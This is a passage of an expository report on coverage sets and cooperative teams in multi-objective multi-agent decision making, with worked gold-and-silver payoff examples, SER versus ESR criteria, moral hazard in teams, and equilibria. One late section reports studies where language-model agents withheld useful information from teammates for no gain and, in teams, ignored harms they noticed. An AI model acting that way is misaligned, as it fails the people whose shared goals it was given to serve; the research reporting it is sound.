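# Coverage sets as the solution for cooperative teams with a shared reward

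## Background: joint policies, several objectives and utility functions

A coverage set is a collection of plans for a group that contains at least one best plan for every set of priorities the group may turn out to have. The idea belongs to multi-objective multi-agent decision making, a field that draws on artificial intelligence and game theory to study groups of decision-makers with several objectives. The operator of a wind farm, for example, wants the turbines to produce a lot of power with little wear, and the setting of one turbine changes the wind that reaches the next. Most research on such groups assumes a single number to maximise. With several numbers and no settled way to weigh them, there may be no single best plan, so researchers compute a set of plans instead. Coverage sets best suit groups whose members all share the same results and serve the same interest, such as the vans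 of one company.

### One choice, made together

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a robot, a program or a driver. When several agents choose at the same moment, their choices, listed one per agent, form a joint action. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in their textbook *Multiagent Systems*, call this list an action profile and illustrate it with two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each driver picks left or right, so there are four joint actions. Whether driving on the left is good depends on what the other driver does, so the theory assigns results to joint actions rather than individual actions.

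The two drivers care about one thing, so a single number can describe their result. With several objectives, the result is a reward vector, which has one number for each objective. Quantities that people want to keep small get a minus sign. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives a commuting example in which a train ride with a fare of 5 and a travel time of 30 becomes the vector (−5, −30), and a taxi ride alone becomes (−20, −10). Commuters who travel separately each get their own vector. In a problem with a team reward, every agent receives the same vector, but that alone doesn't make a group a single team.

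A joint policy specifies how every agent in the team acts. For a one-shot choice, the simplest joint policy is a single joint action. A joint policy may also randomise, giving each joint action some probability. The value vector of a joint policy lists the expected total reward for each objective. If the policy randomises, its value vector is the average of the joint actions' vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

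### Three agents, gold and silver

A small problem from *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) illustrates these definitions. Three agents each have two actions, which the paper marks with a dot or a bar over the letter and this report writes as D and B. The two objectives are called gold and silver here for illustration, since the paper's tables contain only numbers.

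The team's reward has two parts, and each part depends on only two of the agents. Agents 1 and 2 settle one part between them:

| | Agent 2 plays D | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays D** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |

Agents 2 and 3 settle the other:

| | Agent 3 plays D | Agent 3 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays D** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

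These are local payoff tables. The team reward is the sum of one entry from each. Writing the actions of agents 1, 2 and 3 in order, DDB means that agents 1 and 2 play D while agent 3 plays B, and the team receives (4, 1) + (1, 3) = (5, 4), that is, 5 gold and 4 silver. Three agents with two actions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions:

| Joint action | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 2 and 3 | Total (gold, silver) |
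|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 2) |
| DDB | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 4) |
| DBD | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| DBB | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| BDD | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| BDB | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 5) |
| BBD | (3, 6) | (0, 0) | (3, 6) |
| BBB | (3, 6) | (1, 1) | (4, 7) |

The total belongs to the team, and no agent has a private share of it. Agents 1 and 3 never appear in the same table, so once agent 1 knows what agent 2 will do, it can choose without considering agent 3. Roijers and colleagues call a model with this structure a coordination graph.

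Even this small problem requires coordination. Suppose the team plays DDD and wants more silver. If agent 2 alone switches to B, the joint policy becomes DBD and the team gets nothing. If agent 1 alone switches, silver rises only from 2 to 3. To reach the large silver totals, 6 and 7, agents 1 and 2 must switch together.

Roijers and colleagues also give an example of such a problem. Each morning, a mining company must decide which nearby mine the van from each village should take its workers to. The mines differ in how much of each metal a worker can extract. One owner collects all the revenue. Metal prices keep changing after the company has planned the routes, and each change can alter which assignment of vans is best.

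### Acting over many steps

Most practical problems involve a sequence of choices, where each joint action changes the situation in which the agents choose next. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version for a team. At each time step the environment is in some state, and each agent observes part of it. Each agent has its own policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each of its actions based on what it observes. The joint policy π = (π¹, …, πᴺ) is the collection of these policies for N agents. Together, the chosen actions produce a reward vector for the team and the next state, which may be partly random.

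Over a whole run the rewards add up to a return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward vector of one step, and γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. The sum runs separately for each objective, so G is itself a vector. The value vector of the joint policy is the expected return:

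V(π) = E[G | π]

E denotes the average over the randomness in both the environment and the agents' choices. A one-shot choice is the special case with a single step.

From a given starting point, a joint policy has one value vector, but its return can differ from run to run. Delivery vans following the same route plan may average 40 parcels a day but deliver 60 on some days and 20 on others. Whether that variation matters depends on the user.

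In Xia and Herrmann's version, agents see only local information. Rădulescu and colleagues restrict their survey to agents that see the full state, because partial observability complicates the model considerably, but they note that the same definitions of a solution apply in both cases.

### From a vector to a single number

With one objective, any two policies can be compared because either one has a higher value or they tie. Value vectors can't always be ranked this way. For example, DDD brings more gold than BBB but less silver, and the tables don't show which is better. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, value vectors only partially order the policies, and ranking the rest requires extra information about priorities.

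A utility function u supplies that information. It takes a vector and returns one number for how good that vector is for the user. Much of the literature calls it a scalarisation function, because it turns a vector into a scalar, which is the mathematician's word for a single number. The most common kind is linear:

u(v) = w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight vector w has one non-negative weight for each of the d objectives, and the weights sum to one. Requiring them to sum to one doesn't change how outcomes are ranked. For example, if gold sells at 60 a unit and silver at 20, dividing both prices by 80 gives the weights 0.75 and 0.25. This divides every possible revenue by 80, so their order stays the same.

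At these weights, DDD has utility 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75 and BBB has 4.75, and DDD is the best of the eight joint actions. Swapping the two weights lowers DDD's utility to 3.25 and raises BBB's to 6.25, making BBB the best.

Linear utility suits goods traded at a fixed price per unit, but some preferences are nonlinear. Rădulescu and colleagues give the case of a user who needs a minimum amount of one objective and gets no utility below that minimum. Another case is a jeweller who makes an alloy of equal parts gold and silver. The scarcer metal limits how much alloy the jeweller can make, so utility is the smaller of the two amounts. For the jeweller, DDD is worth only 2, while DDB and BBB are worth 4 each. No fixed pair of prices can express this preference, because extra gold is valuable to the jeweller only when there is spare silver to match it.

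### Averaging before or after applying utility

When returns vary from run to run, there are two common places to apply the utility function. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the user first averages the return over many runs and then computes the utility of that average. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the user computes the utility of each run and then averages the utilities. The team looks for the joint policy π that maximises one of these quantities:

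SER: u(E[G | π]) = u(V(π))

ESR: E[u(G) | π]

Whether SER or ESR is right depends on how the user experiences the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SER with a company whose servers process large numbers of videos every day, and which cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay. Its example for ESR is a patient who undergoes a treatment once and experiences only that outcome, not the average over all patients. The same activity can call for either criterion. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes one commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times, so that early days make up for late ones (SER), and another who pays a fine for each late arrival (ESR).

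For linear utility the choice makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

E[w · G | π] = w · E[G | π] = w · V(π)

For non-linear utility, the choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking. Suppose the three agents all see the same coin flip, and play DDD on heads and BBB on tails. The team gets (7, 2) half the time and (4, 7) half the time, for an average of (5.5, 4.5). The jeweller's utility under SER is the smaller of 5.5 and 4.5, which is 4.5. Under ESR it is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. Playing DDB every time gives 4 under both criteria. A jeweller who stores the metal and makes the alloy at the end of the year should therefore prefer the coin, while one who must use each day's metal that day should prefer DDB.

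Whether SER or ESR is higher depends on the utility function. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-agent game in which one way of playing gives (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal chance, for an average of (2, 2). If utility is the product of the two numbers, SER is 4 and ESR is 3. If utility is the sum of their squares, which rewards lopsided results, SER is 8 and ESR is 10.

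Classical utility theory resembles ESR. Shoham and Leyton-Brown present von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy six conditions, including transitivity, ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. SER is compatible with this when the user receives the long-run average, as the jeweller with a storeroom does, but it is hard to defend for a decision that someone faces only once. Even so, according to Hayes and colleagues, SER is the more common criterion in multi-objective planning and learning, while game theorists mostly use ESR. ESR is difficult to use partly because standard learning methods split the total reward into what the agents have received so far and what is still to come, and a non-linear utility of the total does not split that way.

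Mertens and colleagues add a third criterion, which applies utility to the reward of each step and sums the results. For a one-shot choice, this is the same as ESR. The per-step criterion suits immediate harm, such as injury from car crashes. Injury grows faster than the force of the impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one heavy collision. Mertens and colleagues also argue that one problem can need all three criteria. For example, workers who handle toxic substances face danger from a large dose in one day, from the total over a month, and from small doses over years.

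### What counts as a solution

A solution concept defines what counts as a solution to a decision problem. With one agent and one objective, the obvious definition is a policy with the highest expected return. When agents have separate interests, we have to choose a definition. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

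With several objectives, the solution concept again has to be chosen, even if nobody in the group disagrees. The survey by Roijers and colleagues proposes deriving it from the user's utility, whereas many researchers take it as an axiom that one particular kind of set is always the answer. Hayes and colleagues turn this proposal into a sequence of steps: collect what is known about the utility function, decide which kinds of policy are acceptable, derive the solution concept from both, and only then choose an algorithm. Which policies are acceptable matters in practice, since patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random.

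If the mining company knew tomorrow's prices when it planned, this procedure would lead to a single joint policy, the one with the highest revenue at those prices. If it learns the prices only after planning, it needs to have both DDD and BBB ready, given the eight totals above, and a coverage set is the appropriate solution concept.

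## What makes a group of agents one team

The mining company can plan for all its vans at once because one owner collects the revenue, and the drivers' own preferences among metals don't matter. The vans have both a team reward, because every agent receives the same reward vector, and team utility, because every agent serves the same utility function.

With one objective, a team reward nearly guarantees agreement, because agents who all want more of the same number rank outcomes that don't involve chance in the same order. In the usual classification of multi-agent problems, which Rădulescu and colleagues set out, a group is therefore cooperative if all its agents have the same reward function.

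When there are several objectives, agents can share a reward and still disagree. Suppose that in the gold and silver problem agent 1 uses the weights 0.75 for gold and 0.25 for silver, while agent 2 uses the reverse. Both receive the same reward vector whatever the team plays, but agent 1 prefers DDD and agent 2 prefers BBB.

Agents can also share a utility function and still compete. For example, two self-employed drivers might have identical tastes, and a rich mine might have room for only one van. The driver who gets the place earns (3, 1), and the other earns (1, 1) elsewhere. They compete for the place because both like gold.

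### Crossing reward with utility

Rădulescu and colleagues base their taxonomy on this distinction. Rewards are either team rewards or individual rewards, and there are three kinds of utility. Under team utility all agents serve one interest, and under individual utility each agent pursues its own. Social-choice utility reflects the view of someone outside the group, such as a government, who wants an outcome that is good for the agents overall. The table gives an example of each combination and its solution concept in the taxonomy.

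| | Team utility | Social-choice utility | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Vans of one company: coverage set | Road maintenance for a government: mechanism design | Friends choosing a holiday: coverage set plus negotiation, or an equilibrium |
| **Individual reward** | Left out | Auction: mechanism design | Commuters: equilibrium, or a coverage set of best responses to the others |

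Mechanism design means choosing rules and payments that lead self-interested agents to the outcome the planner wants. Each combination has an SER and an ESR version.

The taxonomy leaves out individual reward with team utility, which Rădulescu and colleagues call "not realistic". They reason that if each agent applies the same function to a different reward vector, the agents get different utilities and their interests may conflict, as with the two self-employed drivers. They therefore count such agents as having individual utilities.

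A shared reward can also describe a company that records each van's takings separately, as long as a single owner's utility decides. That utility depends on every van's takings, so the modeller can redefine the reward as a shared one. If only the total matters, the team reward is the sum, (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2), and it makes no difference which van gets the rich mine. If the owner also wants the drivers to earn similar amounts, the sum leaves out too much information, but the modeller can use one longer vector, (3, 1, 1, 1), as the team reward. Any function of the separate vectors is also a function of the longer one, so separate rewards judged by a single owner don't need a model of their own.

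### Playing for the same side

Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate team utility with agents who work for a single company and players on the same football team. Membership of a group doesn't by itself create a utility function. Under the rules of football, the whole side wins, draws or loses together. The club or the coach sets the priorities, such as whether to protect a narrow lead or attack for a better goal difference. Players also have their own contracts and reputations, which the result of the match doesn't fully capture.

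A cricket batsman who reaches 50 or 100 runs gains personal credit, although that run adds no more to the side's total than any other. In *I Take Care of My Own*, Gauriot and Page (2015) measured how this jump in personal reward affects play, using data from more than 3,500 one-day internationals between 1971 and 2014. They found that batsmen played more cautiously as they approached a landmark. Each side faces a limited number of balls in one-day cricket, so caution that protects a personal score can reduce the side's total.

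A modeller can describe the batsman's conflict in two ways. If the landmark is a private reward, the players have individual rewards. If the landmark is one more objective in a vector that everybody receives, the players have a team reward but weigh that objective differently. The side is not one team under either description. It would become one if the batsman gave the landmark no weight, or if the captain could decide how he bats.

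A shared goal is an even weaker basis, because people can agree on what matters without agreeing on how much each thing matters. Rădulescu and colleagues describe friends who let software agents choose their holiday, with one agent for each friend. The friends agree on four objectives: low cost, a short distance from the hotel to the beach, many hours of sun, and many museums and other sights within 20 kilometres. They will all go on the same holiday, so they receive the same vector, but one may care mostly about the museums and another about the beach. To have team utility, the friends would also need to agree on the trade-offs, for example by adopting a common scoring formula or letting one friend decide.

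### Common interest as an assumption

Economists began to study teams in this strict sense in the 1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization" and proposed studying it as a first step towards understanding organisations in general. His later book with Roy Radner, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Levenson quotes this definition in *The Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011). The word "only" excludes the batsman close to a personal milestone and the friends on holiday.

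Marschak and Radner assume a common interest from the start. This lets them isolate a separate problem, that members of an organisation know different things. One van driver may know that a road has flooded while another knows that a mine is short of tools. Even if both want exactly what the owner wants, somebody must decide what each should report and how each should act on what they know.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, states the model formally. A joint strategy β specifies what every member observes, reports and does. The state of the world s is uncertain and follows a probability distribution P. The payoff function ω gives one number for each combination of joint strategy and state, and the team chooses β to maximise the expected payoff:

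E[ω(β, s)] = ∫ ω(β, s) dP(s)

This formula contains one payoff function and one probability distribution, so the theory assumes common beliefs as well as common interests. If two members want the same thing but disagree about how likely the road is to flood, they may prefer different routes. The value vector V(π) depends on the same assumption, because it is an average based on a single set of probabilities.

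Nobody in a team with a shared reward has a reason to lie or shirk. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a central authority that works out which messages each member should send and which actions each should take. Members follow these instructions without further reward because doing so serves their own interest.

Members with a common interest can still coordinate badly. Suppose all three agents in the gold and silver problem serve a utility function with weights of 0.4 for gold and 0.6 for silver, and they play DDB, which is worth 4.4. Utility falls to 3.8 if only agent 1 changes its action, to 1 if only agent 2 does, and to 4 if only agent 3 does. DDB is therefore a Nash equilibrium, yet BBB is worth 5.8. A poor result is weak evidence that the members want different things, since they may have failed to change together.

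A common interest may not be enough to make a group a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers the simplest case, asking whether two agents can count as one collective agent when they share a utility function and each chooses the best reply to the other. In the gold and silver problem, a single decision-maker controlling all three agents would switch from DDB to BBB, while three agents who each only reply to the others would stay at DDB.

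### What an owner can supply

The obvious source of a company's single utility function is its owner. In Groves's model, the payoff function ω belongs to the head of the organisation. The organisation is a team if the employees share the head's preferences or behave as if they did, so a company can be a team even if its employees privately disagree with its priorities.

Departments with different priorities put this to the test. Suppose a company can ship its goods by sea, at a cost of 2 and a delivery time of 8, or by air, at a cost of 7 and a delivery time of 2. The reward vectors are (−2, −8) and (−7, −2). The purchasing department mostly wants to save money, the sales department mostly wants speed, and the owner weighs the two equally:

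| | Weights (cost, time) | Sea | Air | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing** | (0.8, 0.2) | −3.2 | −6.0 | Sea |
| **Sales** | (0.2, 0.8) | −6.8 | −3.0 | Air |
| **Owner** | (0.5, 0.5) | −5.0 | −4.5 | Air |

If purchasing books the freight and acts on its own ranking, the goods go by sea, against the owner's wishes. The company has a team reward, since both departments belong to the same firm and face the same cost and delay. But it lacks team utility, because purchasing makes the decision without using the owner's utility function. A bonus for staying under budget would make the problem worse.

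Groves examines two familiar ways to bring employees into line. The owner can pay a wage to employees who take the right decision and dismiss those who don't. To apply this rule, the owner must know what every employee did and also what each of them should have done, which is unrealistic in a complex organisation. Alternatively, the owner can pay each employee i a fixed salary Aᵢ plus a positive share αᵢ of the organisation's payoff:

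payᵢ = αᵢω + Aᵢ

Pay then rises whenever ω rises, so employees who want as much pay as possible rank joint strategies in the same order as the owner. The owner only needs to know the total payoff. But everybody shares the loss when one employee makes a bad decision.

Profit sharing also works when nobody yet knows the utility function. If the mining company gives each driver a share of revenue, every driver's pay will depend on whatever metal prices turn out to be, so the owner and all the drivers will prefer the same joint policy. Team utility requires one function to apply to everyone, but Rădulescu and colleagues explicitly allow that function to be unknown while the agents plan.

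A conglomerate, a company made up of largely independent units, is harder to turn into a team. In Groves's model of one, each unit keeps its own profit, and the head makes a central decision, such as how to allocate a scarce resource, after hearing from the managers. A manager can then gain by sending false information, for instance by exaggerating the unit's needs. Groves proves that suitable pay rules can make it worthwhile for managers to report accurately and take the decisions the head would want. The head needs no extra information to apply the rules. The proof relies on conditions that real companies may not meet, including that each manager's private information reveals nothing about the circumstances of the other units.

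Evidence from a company also suggests that the reward scheme matters. Levenson describes a 1995 study by Wageman of service technicians at Xerox. Technicians performed well when they worked in groups for group rewards or alone for individual rewards. Combining group work with individual rewards, or individual work with group rewards, led to worse performance. The study measured performance rather than utility functions, but it fits the view that organising people as a group is different from giving them a common interest.

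### Shared output, private effort

Profit sharing gives everyone the owner's ranking only if employees care about nothing except pay. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied what happens when they also care about how much effort they make. His definition of a team is looser than Marschak and Radner's. According to Levenson, it covers individuals "organized so that their productive inputs are related". Two people who load cargo too heavy for either to lift alone fit this definition, whether or not they want the same thing.

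Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a clear statement and proof of Holmstrom's main result. Each of n members chooses an effort level aᵢ, and their efforts together produce an output x. Nobody can observe another member's effort, so pay can depend only on output. Member i receives sᵢ(x), bears a private effort cost vᵢ(aᵢ), and ends up with

sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ)

The best outcome for the group maximises the surplus, which is output minus everyone's effort costs. Holmstrom proved that, under general conditions on output and costs, no way of dividing the whole output among the members makes the surplus-maximising efforts a Nash equilibrium.

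For example, suppose two members produce x = a₁ + a₂, where aᵢ is member i's effort and costs that member aᵢ²/2. The surplus is largest when both choose an effort of 1. Output is then 2, each bears a cost of 0.5, and the surplus is 1. If they split output equally, each nets 0.5. But a member who cuts effort to 0.5 while the other stays at 1 gets half of 1.5, or 0.75, at a cost of 0.125, and so nets 0.625. The other member nets 0.25. In equilibrium both choose an effort of 0.5, the surplus falls to 0.75, and each nets 0.375.

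No other way of dividing the output would help. Starting from an effort of 1, a member who works slightly less saves about as much effort cost as the group loses in output. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least the full loss. Since nobody knows who worked less, the rule must cut both members' pay by that amount, so total pay must fall by at least twice the loss. But the members always share exactly what they produce, so total pay can fall only by the loss. With n members, total pay would have to fall by at least n times the loss. Border's proof extends this reasoning to rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

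Holmstrom's problem does not meet the team reward condition. Output is common, but each member receives a personal vector of their own pay and effort cost. In the example, the members have the same utility function, pay minus effort cost, so the problem combines individual rewards with team utility, a combination that Rădulescu and colleagues leave out. If a modeller instead lists both members' pay and effort costs in one vector, the reward becomes common, but team utility fails because each member counts only their own two of the four entries. Marschak and Radner's members would count all four and maximise the surplus.

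Profit sharing creates a team in Groves's model but not in Holmstrom's, because Groves's employees care only about pay. In the two-person example, a member who receives a share α of the output chooses effort α, so a 10% share leads to one tenth of the efficient effort. Groves acknowledges that a larger share would probably motivate people more, but his method doesn't cover this.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outside owner who can keep part of the output. In the example, the owner could promise each member 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. If both work fully, each gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the owner keeps 0.4. A member who works any less loses the whole payment. Holmstrom concludes that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything among their members.

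This contract makes cooperation an equilibrium, but it doesn't give the members a common interest, because each would still prefer to have the output without the effort. The contract also has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because a member who had to produce an output of 2 alone would bear a cost of 2 for a payment of 0.8. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that such contracts don't generally achieve the best outcome when members dislike risk.

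### Agents built to serve one goal

Software seems to avoid these problems. The program that controls a wind turbine has no personal interest in saving effort or advancing a career. A designer can send the same reward vector to every turbine's program and compute a joint policy for the operator's utility function. If each program carries out its part of that policy, whether the turbines have team utility depends only on whom they serve.

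Software agents don't necessarily serve a single user, however. *Worse Together* (2026) studies language model agents, which are programs that act by generating text, in settings where different users have separate agents. For example, researchers may share a computing budget, or personal assistants may arrange a group booking. In four environments, separate agents often performed worse than a single coordinator, although the size and direction of the difference varied. These agents are more like the friends on holiday than the turbines of one wind farm.

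A further objection is that agents that choose their own actions may not pursue the goal they receive, even when there is only one user. An instruction such as "maximise the group's revenue" states a utility function but doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested this with eight widely used language models. Agents took turns to request information, send it and complete tasks. They could send information without penalty and keep a copy, so an agent that wanted to maximise group revenue had no reason to refuse. Some models still withheld useful information, with no benefit to themselves. The environment recorded a separate payoff for each agent, and helping another agent left the helper's payoff unchanged. The agents thus had individual rewards as well as an instruction to serve the group, and some did not act as one team.

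Failure alone doesn't show that agents have different goals, because small errors add up in a large group. In an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team of ten agents succeeded only if all ten took the correct final action. Each agent was correct about 96% of the time, so if their errors were independent, the team would succeed about 66.5% of the time (0.96¹⁰). It actually succeeded 68.9% of the time, so individual mistakes are enough to explain its failures.

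How work is divided can also change which trade-off a team makes. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) gave language model agents tasks with a safety goal and a business goal that they could not fully achieve together, and compared teams with a single agent. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they saw harm they would have acted to prevent if working alone. The study suggests that teams behave more like a well-behaved single agent when their members know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to act on them.

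## How a team reduces to a single decision-maker

When a group has both a team reward and team utility, we can treat it as a single decision-maker. Rădulescu and colleagues call this flattening, and they do it by replacing the team with one imagined agent that controls every member's actions. In the gold and silver problem, three members each choose between two actions, so the imagined agent chooses among eight joint actions. Flattening lets teams use the solution concepts and algorithms that already exist for single agents with several objectives.

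The argument for flattening has four premises:

1. Every member receives the same reward vector.
2. Every member serves the same utility function, under the same criterion (SER or ESR).
3. The team chooses its joint policy as a whole.
4. The imagined agent can carry out exactly the policies that the team can carry out.

If all four conditions hold, the team and the imagined agent choose among the same value vectors by the same standard, so the same choice is best for both.

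Team members must share a criterion as well as rewards and utility. For example, two members who both serve the jeweller can still disagree. One who uses SER prefers to flip a coin between DDD and BBB, while one who uses ESR prefers DDB every time.

### When every member sees the full state

Flattening is simplest when all members observe the full state of the environment. A deterministic policy of the imagined agent then assigns a joint action to each state s:

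π(s) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A policy π for the imagined agent becomes a policy for the team if each member i follows the rule πᵢ(s) = aᵢ, where aᵢ is the i-th entry of π(s). All members see the same s, so their choices combine into the joint action π(s). Conversely, any list of n individual rules combines into one policy for the imagined agent. The deterministic policies of the team and of the imagined agent therefore match one to one.

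Matching policies also have matching results. The rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and the joint action, and these are the same in both versions. Every possible run therefore has the same probability and the same return, which gives

V(π₁, …, πₙ) = V(π)

The two versions have the same distribution of returns, so they have the same utility under both ESR and SER. This holds for every utility function, including one that is not yet known. Splitting each policy in the imagined agent's coverage set into individual rules therefore gives a coverage set for the team.

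Randomised policies don't always split this way. The imagined agent can flip one coin to choose between DDD and BBB, but three members who flip separate coins will often mix the two plans, so they need shared randomness.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the single-objective version of this result. If all agents see the state and share a reward, the best joint policy has the same value as the best policy of a single controller who picks joint actions, and some deterministic policy achieves that value. Garrido-Merchán adds that people often read too much into the result. It shows that a good joint policy exists, but not that agents who choose separately will find it.

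### Choosing the joint policy as a whole

Suppose the mining company has given each van both the gold plan, DDD, and the silver plan, BBB. Metal prices then change in favour of silver, but only agents 2 and 3 learn of it. Agent 1 follows the gold plan and plays D, while the others follow the silver plan and play B. The result, DBB, yields (1, 1). Each agent has followed its part of a good plan, yet the team's utility is 1 at any weights, while the better of the two plans is always worth at least 5.125.

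This can also happen when everyone has the same information. If gold has a weight of 0.625, DDD and BBB are both worth 5.125, and members who break the tie differently can again end up at DBB. Garrido-Merchán gives a simpler case where two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One pair of agents may learn to always send the first symbol, and another pair to always send the second. Both pairs have found an optimal joint policy, but an agent from one pair scores 0 with an agent from the other.

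A team can choose as a whole without a commander giving orders during the run. One planner can compute the joint policy in advance and give each member its part, or every member can run the same computation on the same data with the same tie-breaking rule.

This requirement is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, which is too weak a test of a team's joint policy. The table shows why, using weights of 0.6 for gold and 0.4 for silver.

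| Joint action | Members who have switched from DDD | Value vector | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | None | (7, 2) | 5.0 |
| BDD | Agent 1 | (4, 3) | 3.6 |
| DBD | Agent 2 | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| DDB | Agent 3 | (5, 4) | 4.6 |
| BBD | Agents 1 and 2 | (3, 6) | 4.2 |
| BDB | Agents 1 and 3 | (2, 5) | 3.2 |
| DBB | Agents 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | 1.0 |
| BBB | All three | (4, 7) | 5.2 |

DDD is a strict Nash equilibrium, so any member who switches alone lowers the team's utility. Two members who switch together also lower it, but if all three switch, it rises from 5.0 to 5.2.

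BBB also passes the test, and at every weight vector. If any one member switches action, the team gets (1, 1), (2, 5) or (3, 6), all with less of both metals than BBB gives. BBB is therefore an equilibrium even when silver is worthless and the team could have 7 units of gold instead of 4.

Garrido-Merchán proves that every optimal joint policy of a team is a Nash equilibrium. If one member could gain by deviating, the whole team would gain, so the original policy wouldn't be optimal. But an equilibrium can be suboptimal, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two agents each get 0 if both choose the first action, K if both choose the second, and −P if they differ, where K and P are positive. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium however large K is, because an agent who switches alone gets −P instead of 0.

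Control theorists, who study the same problem under the name of decentralised control, call such an equilibrium person-by-person optimal. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) describe the usual way to find one, which is to guess a strategy for every member, then repeatedly replace one member's strategy with the best reply to the others until no member can do better by changing strategy alone. They note that the result is optimal for the team under certain conditions, but not in general.

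Agents that learn separately may even be drawn towards the worst equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows this with the following shared payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays X** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Y** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays Z** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A controller that picks joint actions gets the payoff of 10 immediately. But if agent 1 learns by trial and error while agent 2 is still trying actions at random, agent 1 gets an average of −3.33 from X, −4.67 from Y and 1.33 from Z, so it prefers Z. Agent 2 faces the same averages, and both settle on Z for a payoff of 4. X leads to the best outcome, but its average payoff is negative when the partner hasn't yet settled on it.

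### Nash equilibrium with several objectives

When nobody knows the utility function yet, the ordinary Nash test doesn't apply directly because members have no single number to improve. Game theorists have extended the idea to vectors with the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no member can improve any objective by changing only its own policy without making another objective worse.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Pareto-Nash condition admits too many policies to guide a cooperative team. The gold and silver problem supports this. Four of its eight joint actions are Pareto-Nash equilibria: DDD, DDB, BDD and BBB. The condition admits BDD, which yields (4, 3), even though DDB yields more of both metals, (5, 4). To move from BDD to DDB, agents 1 and 3 must both switch, and if either switches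 alone, the team loses some gold or some silver.

In an example by Wang and colleagues, the condition rules out nothing. Two agents each choose the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, from −1 to 1, and draw their action from it. Raising either mean always increases the first objective and decreases the second, so neither agent can improve one objective without worsening the other. Every pair of means is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

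Two agents who move together can still improve both objectives, although neither can do so by moving alone. If both agents' means start at 0, raising agent 1's to 0.25 and lowering agent 2's to −0.25 increases the first objective by about 1.6% and the second by about 5.3%. Both objectives improve because each agent specialises in the one it is better at. Near the starting point, a small rise in agent 1's mean adds proportionally more to the first objective than it takes from the second, and a small fall in agent 2's mean adds twice as much to the second objective as it takes from the first.

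Wang and colleagues also raise a possible objection to team utility itself. Suppose two self-driving cars meet at a crossroads without traffic lights. If both put a high weight on speed, they may crash, and if both put a high weight on safety, they may both wait. The paper's remedy is to give the agents different weights, so that one tends to yield and the other to go.

This is a method for steering agents that each adjust their own behaviour, and it doesn't show that a team needs more than one utility function. A single planner who values both speed and safety would also send one car first, because members can serve the same utility function while doing different things. This reading also fits the paper's second numerical example, in which two agents follow a team reward together with individual guiding rewards. With the best shared weights they settle at a team reward of −1.5625, and with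 well-chosen separate weights they reach −1.5. But −1.5 is the maximum of the team reward, so a planner who set both agents' behaviour directly would reach it without individual weights. If the agents swap their separate weights, they stay at their starting point, where the team reward is −1.75.

### When members see different things

The splitting argument relies on every member seeing the same state. If members see different things, the imagined agent may be able to follow policies that the real team can't.

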